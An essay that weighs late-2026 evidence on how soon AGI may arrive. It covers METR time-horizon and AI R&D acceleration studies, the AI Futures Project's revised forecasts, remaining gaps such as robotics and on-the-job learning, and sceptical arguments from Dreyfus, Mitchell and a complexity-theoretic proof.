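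If the horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in mid-2028, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months. But nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI. The AI Futures Project once based its forecasts of automated programming on these measurements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they looked for other methods partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. The measurements are good evidence of the pace of progress on one kind of work, but by themselves they provide little evidence of how much other work remains.

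### Work that a computer cannot grade

METR's tasks suit AI because they come with clear instructions and involve programming, which developers have tried harder to improve than any other skill. METR found that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

The timings also come from people who had never seen the project. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. In such cases, the employee the AI is supposed to replace would finish a 12-hour task in a little over an hour.

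The models still struggle with tasks that call for judgement. In one of METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had seen similar weaknesses in June, when it tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research problem, it misjudged which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered.

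Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models named in the title lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 tests. This result is better evidence of the models' limits than slow adoption elsewhere in the economy, because Epoch was keen to try the models and knew how to use them.

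In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He compared the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time with estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's results. The estimates were too long by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on tests, doubling every four months, it would lag by about 20 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag would be longer. A constant lag would mean that developers mostly need more of the same progress, while a growing one suggests that messy work needs something their methods don't yet provide. A few more months of data from inside the companies would help distinguish these cases, and would probably do more to set the likelihood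 ratio than another proof.

### AI's share of AI research

AI's ability to do AI research matters more here than its ability to do other jobs. An AI that can do this research must already have many of the abilities AGI needs, and it also speeds up the remaining work.

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Writing code is only part of research, and Wiblin notes that staff spend less time on it as AI takes it over. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic made a broader estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based these figures on ratings from its own models, so they deserve some caution.

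How much AI speeds up research by doing part of the work depends on how long the rest takes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% no faster than before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The speed-up would be larger if AI also helped with the remaining 74%, and smaller if researchers had to spend time correcting its work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose which experiments to run, which was expected to be among the last parts of research that AI would learn. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time. The paper compared the models with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as that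 best attempt, and efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This result seems to conflict with METR's experience, in which models designed useless evaluations. The difference is probably that the tasks in *TasteVal* had a goal that could be scored, whereas METR's staff had to decide whether an evaluation was worth having at all. Models seem to have become very good at choosing steps towards a goal they are given, but to still be poor at deciding which goal to pursue.

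METR also ran a small randomised trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. The trial compares two models on one task, so it shows how much the tools improved within a few months, but not how much they speed up a whole laboratory.

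### Whether AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic

That larger claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

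Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80%. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, AI is helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

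- A model's abilities come from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of researchers' work. Making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
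- The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But her calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

### The AI Futures Project's update

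The METR report led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. The group had already moved them during the year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two further events:

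- **A superhuman AI researcher.** At this point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best without AI. All of the group now expect this to happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.
- **AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.** They give this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate, from which they calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a 90% increase is about 70%). Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman researcher.

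| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing help from AI per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

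The straight-line methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so Lifland and colleagues consider some of them conservative. The full model includes this feedback, so it gives the earliest date. That date moves later if the model must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

The close agreement is only limited evidence, because most of these methods start from the same few months of data, much of it from one company. A surprising measurement may also be wrong. Suppose METR would have reported such a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it were not. Someone who had put the probability of a real speed-up that large at 4% should then have raised it to only 18%. METR has other reasons for confidence, including what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their own work, but it published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

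The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees that forecast dates should move earlier, but thinks people should have moved them months before, when the companies were already describing the same acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck was yet visible. But when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it saw a substantial advance on checkable tasks and still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

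Almost all of this is evidence about the pace of research. A laboratory that works twice as fast finishes the remaining work in half the time, but we can't tell from its speed how much work remains. The group's date also depends on an assumption about how much AI's research judgement must improve. If goal-setting or some other ability lags behind the rest, the superhuman researcher could arrive later than predicted even though METR measured the acceleration correctly.

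### What AI still does badly

Physical work is the clearest gap in what existing AI can do, although the gap is shrinking. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised models do much better in controlled settings. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

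Driverless cars are an intermediate case. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, but California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). None of this is strong evidence against AGI arriving soon in Davidson's sense, which covers only cognitive tasks. It is stronger evidence against the early arrival of machines that can do every task, which the survey asked about, and such problems could delay a transformation of the economy for years after AGI arrives.

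Learning on the job is a more serious gap, because it affects office work too. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it by Friday, and after a year knows which colleague to ask and which rules people ignore. Language models can consult notes and long records, but their networks normally don't change between training runs. Nobody knows how much this matters. The agents of late 2025 succeeded without learning on the job, and larger memories might replace it for much other work. But if an experienced employee is ten times as fast as a newcomer, a system that always starts as a newcomer misses out on much of that speed.

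AI's trouble with long projects, which Todd noted early in 2026, has partly gone away. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* described how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, spent 24 days turning a human proof of about 15,000 pages into one that a computer can check. A project's length alone no longer prevents AI from completing it, at least when people direct the work and a computer can check each part.

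Reliability has improved but remains uneven. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help with the mixed group but not with the tasks the model never completes, and an employer who wants to replace a whole team needs those done too.

The effect on jobs is still small. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 0.1% of American workers, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Because companies take time to reorganise, low numbers are weak evidence about what AI can do, but better evidence about how far it is from transforming the economy.

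### The first-step fallacy

Some critics think no list of achievements, however long, would show that AGI is near. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this argument for half a century. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he criticised the belief that AI research has been on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, so that every improvement brings it closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to a monkey climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. The monkey could climb a taller tree every year, and measure its progress exactly, without getting any closer to building a rocket.

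Dreyfus's claim is, in effect, that we would be about as likely to see systems like today's if AGI were a century away as if it were near. That may be true, but the analogy can't establish it, because a critic could use it just as well in the last year before AGI. It becomes evidence only when the critic specifies what is out of reach. Dreyfus did this when he argued that computers would fail because they lacked common sense, the vast unspoken background that lets people see what matters in a situation.

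Language models have acquired far more of that background than Dreyfus expected, just from training on text. They can explain jokes, resolve ambiguous sentences and guess what a badly worded request means. But Mythos 5 failed to identify what mattered in METR's research task, where it pursued the wrong measures of success. Identifying what matters seems not to have been the early barrier to AI that Dreyfus predicted, though he may have been right that it would be among the last problems solved.

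The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four mistakes behind overconfident forecasts:

1. People assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
2. They assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines, and that what is easy for people is easy for machines.
3. They give programs and tests names borrowed from human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and are then misled by the names.
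4. They treat intelligence as something that happens only in the brain, and ignore the body.

The second point has held up well. The company whose models solved the Navier–Stokes problem also makes the model that fails four in ten simple robot tasks. The third is still good advice. METR has to keep explaining that a "time horizon" is not how long an AI can work alone, and *TasteVal* tests a narrower skill than the word "taste" suggests. The fourth looks weaker than it did, since a model trained mostly on text and images now controls a simulated body successfully more than half the time.

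Mitchell's first point has the best historical support. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching hundreds of millions of positions a second.

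The usual reply is that Deep Blue had one ability, while a single language model has thousands, including many its developers never planned. This difference makes the chess precedent much less damaging. But in chess, programming and mathematics alike, a computer can check whether the player has won, the program runs or the proof is valid. A sceptic can therefore count the successes of 2026 as one large success at checkable problems. Rapid progress on work that only people can judge would be the most useful evidence against that view, and so far METR's and Epoch AI's results give it limited support.

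### A forecast of almost no chance by 2032

In October 2025, a sceptic argued on an online forum that the chance of AGI within seven years was well below 0.1%. The sceptic used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to learn from new examples at least as efficiently as people do. The reasons given were that language models mostly memorise, that their developers were running out of data, and that the models failed at practical work. The sceptic concluded that AGI would need a different approach, and that nobody could take one from discovery to AGI in seven years.

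Several of the supporting claims have since failed:

- The sceptic said that language models had produced no new scientific discovery, and agreed that a new proof drawn from the mathematical literature would count as one. Models produced many in 2026.
- The sceptic did not expect rapid improvement in agents. It came within two months.
- The sceptic suggested unfamiliar video games as a test models would fail. The best models now get close to full marks on ARC Prize's puzzle games, though these are simpler than most commercial games.
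- The sceptic cited a METR study in which programmers who used an AI assistant worked 19% more slowly. METR now thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

Other sceptical claims have held up better. The sceptic proposed a test in which an AI would work as a remote employee for three months, communicating only in writing, without anyone noticing that it was an AI. Epoch AI's trial suggests that current models would fail. No one has shown that they learn as efficiently as people, either.

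Some replies on the forum questioned whether AI systems need to learn as efficiently as people. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and a system that is much faster and cheaper than a person could automate a lot of work even if it learned less efficiently. Another reply disputed the seven-year limit, pointing out that language models were the subject of a few obscure papers in 2018 and were passing doctoral-level exams seven years later. The sceptic answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI. That is a fair reason to think a new approach would probably take longer than seven years, but it doesn't come close to justifying a probability of 0.1%. So many of the forecast's supporting claims failed within fourteen months that it should have risen a great deal, even for someone who still thinks AGI by 2032 is unlikely.

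### A claimed proof that AGI is out of reach

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. If the proof is correct, existing systems can't be close to AGI, however capable they seem.

The proof imagines an engineer with ideal conditions, including any learning method and as much accurate data on human behaviour as the method can use. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds to situations as a person might. The standard is very low:

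chance of a human-like response ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible responses and |B_s| is the number of those that a person might give in situation s, so the fraction is the score from choosing at random. The program only has to beat that score by a small margin, ε.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast, general method for finding such programs could also be used to tell quickly whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. Computer scientists know that this problem is extremely hard, and almost all of them believe that no fast method exists for problems this hard. If they are right, the engineer has no fast method either, and the time needed soon becomes astronomical as situations get more complicated.

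Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every possible pattern of situations and responses, including patterns built to hide the answer to a hard puzzle. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method for learning it.

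Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for which kinds of pattern a particular system learns easily, since real networks learn some patterns more easily than others.

Existing systems support his side. The proof doesn't rely on any fact specific to people, so the same reasoning would seem to rule out learning to recognise objects in photographs, which networks have done well for over a decade. Language models also predict what people will write far better than chance. Neither success contradicts the theorem, which concerns how the time needed grows with the size of the problem, but both suggest that the patterns we care about are easier to learn than the hardest ones. The present proof shouldn't change a forecast, though a repaired one would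 be a reason to put more probability on machine learning never reaching AGI, however fast the research goes.
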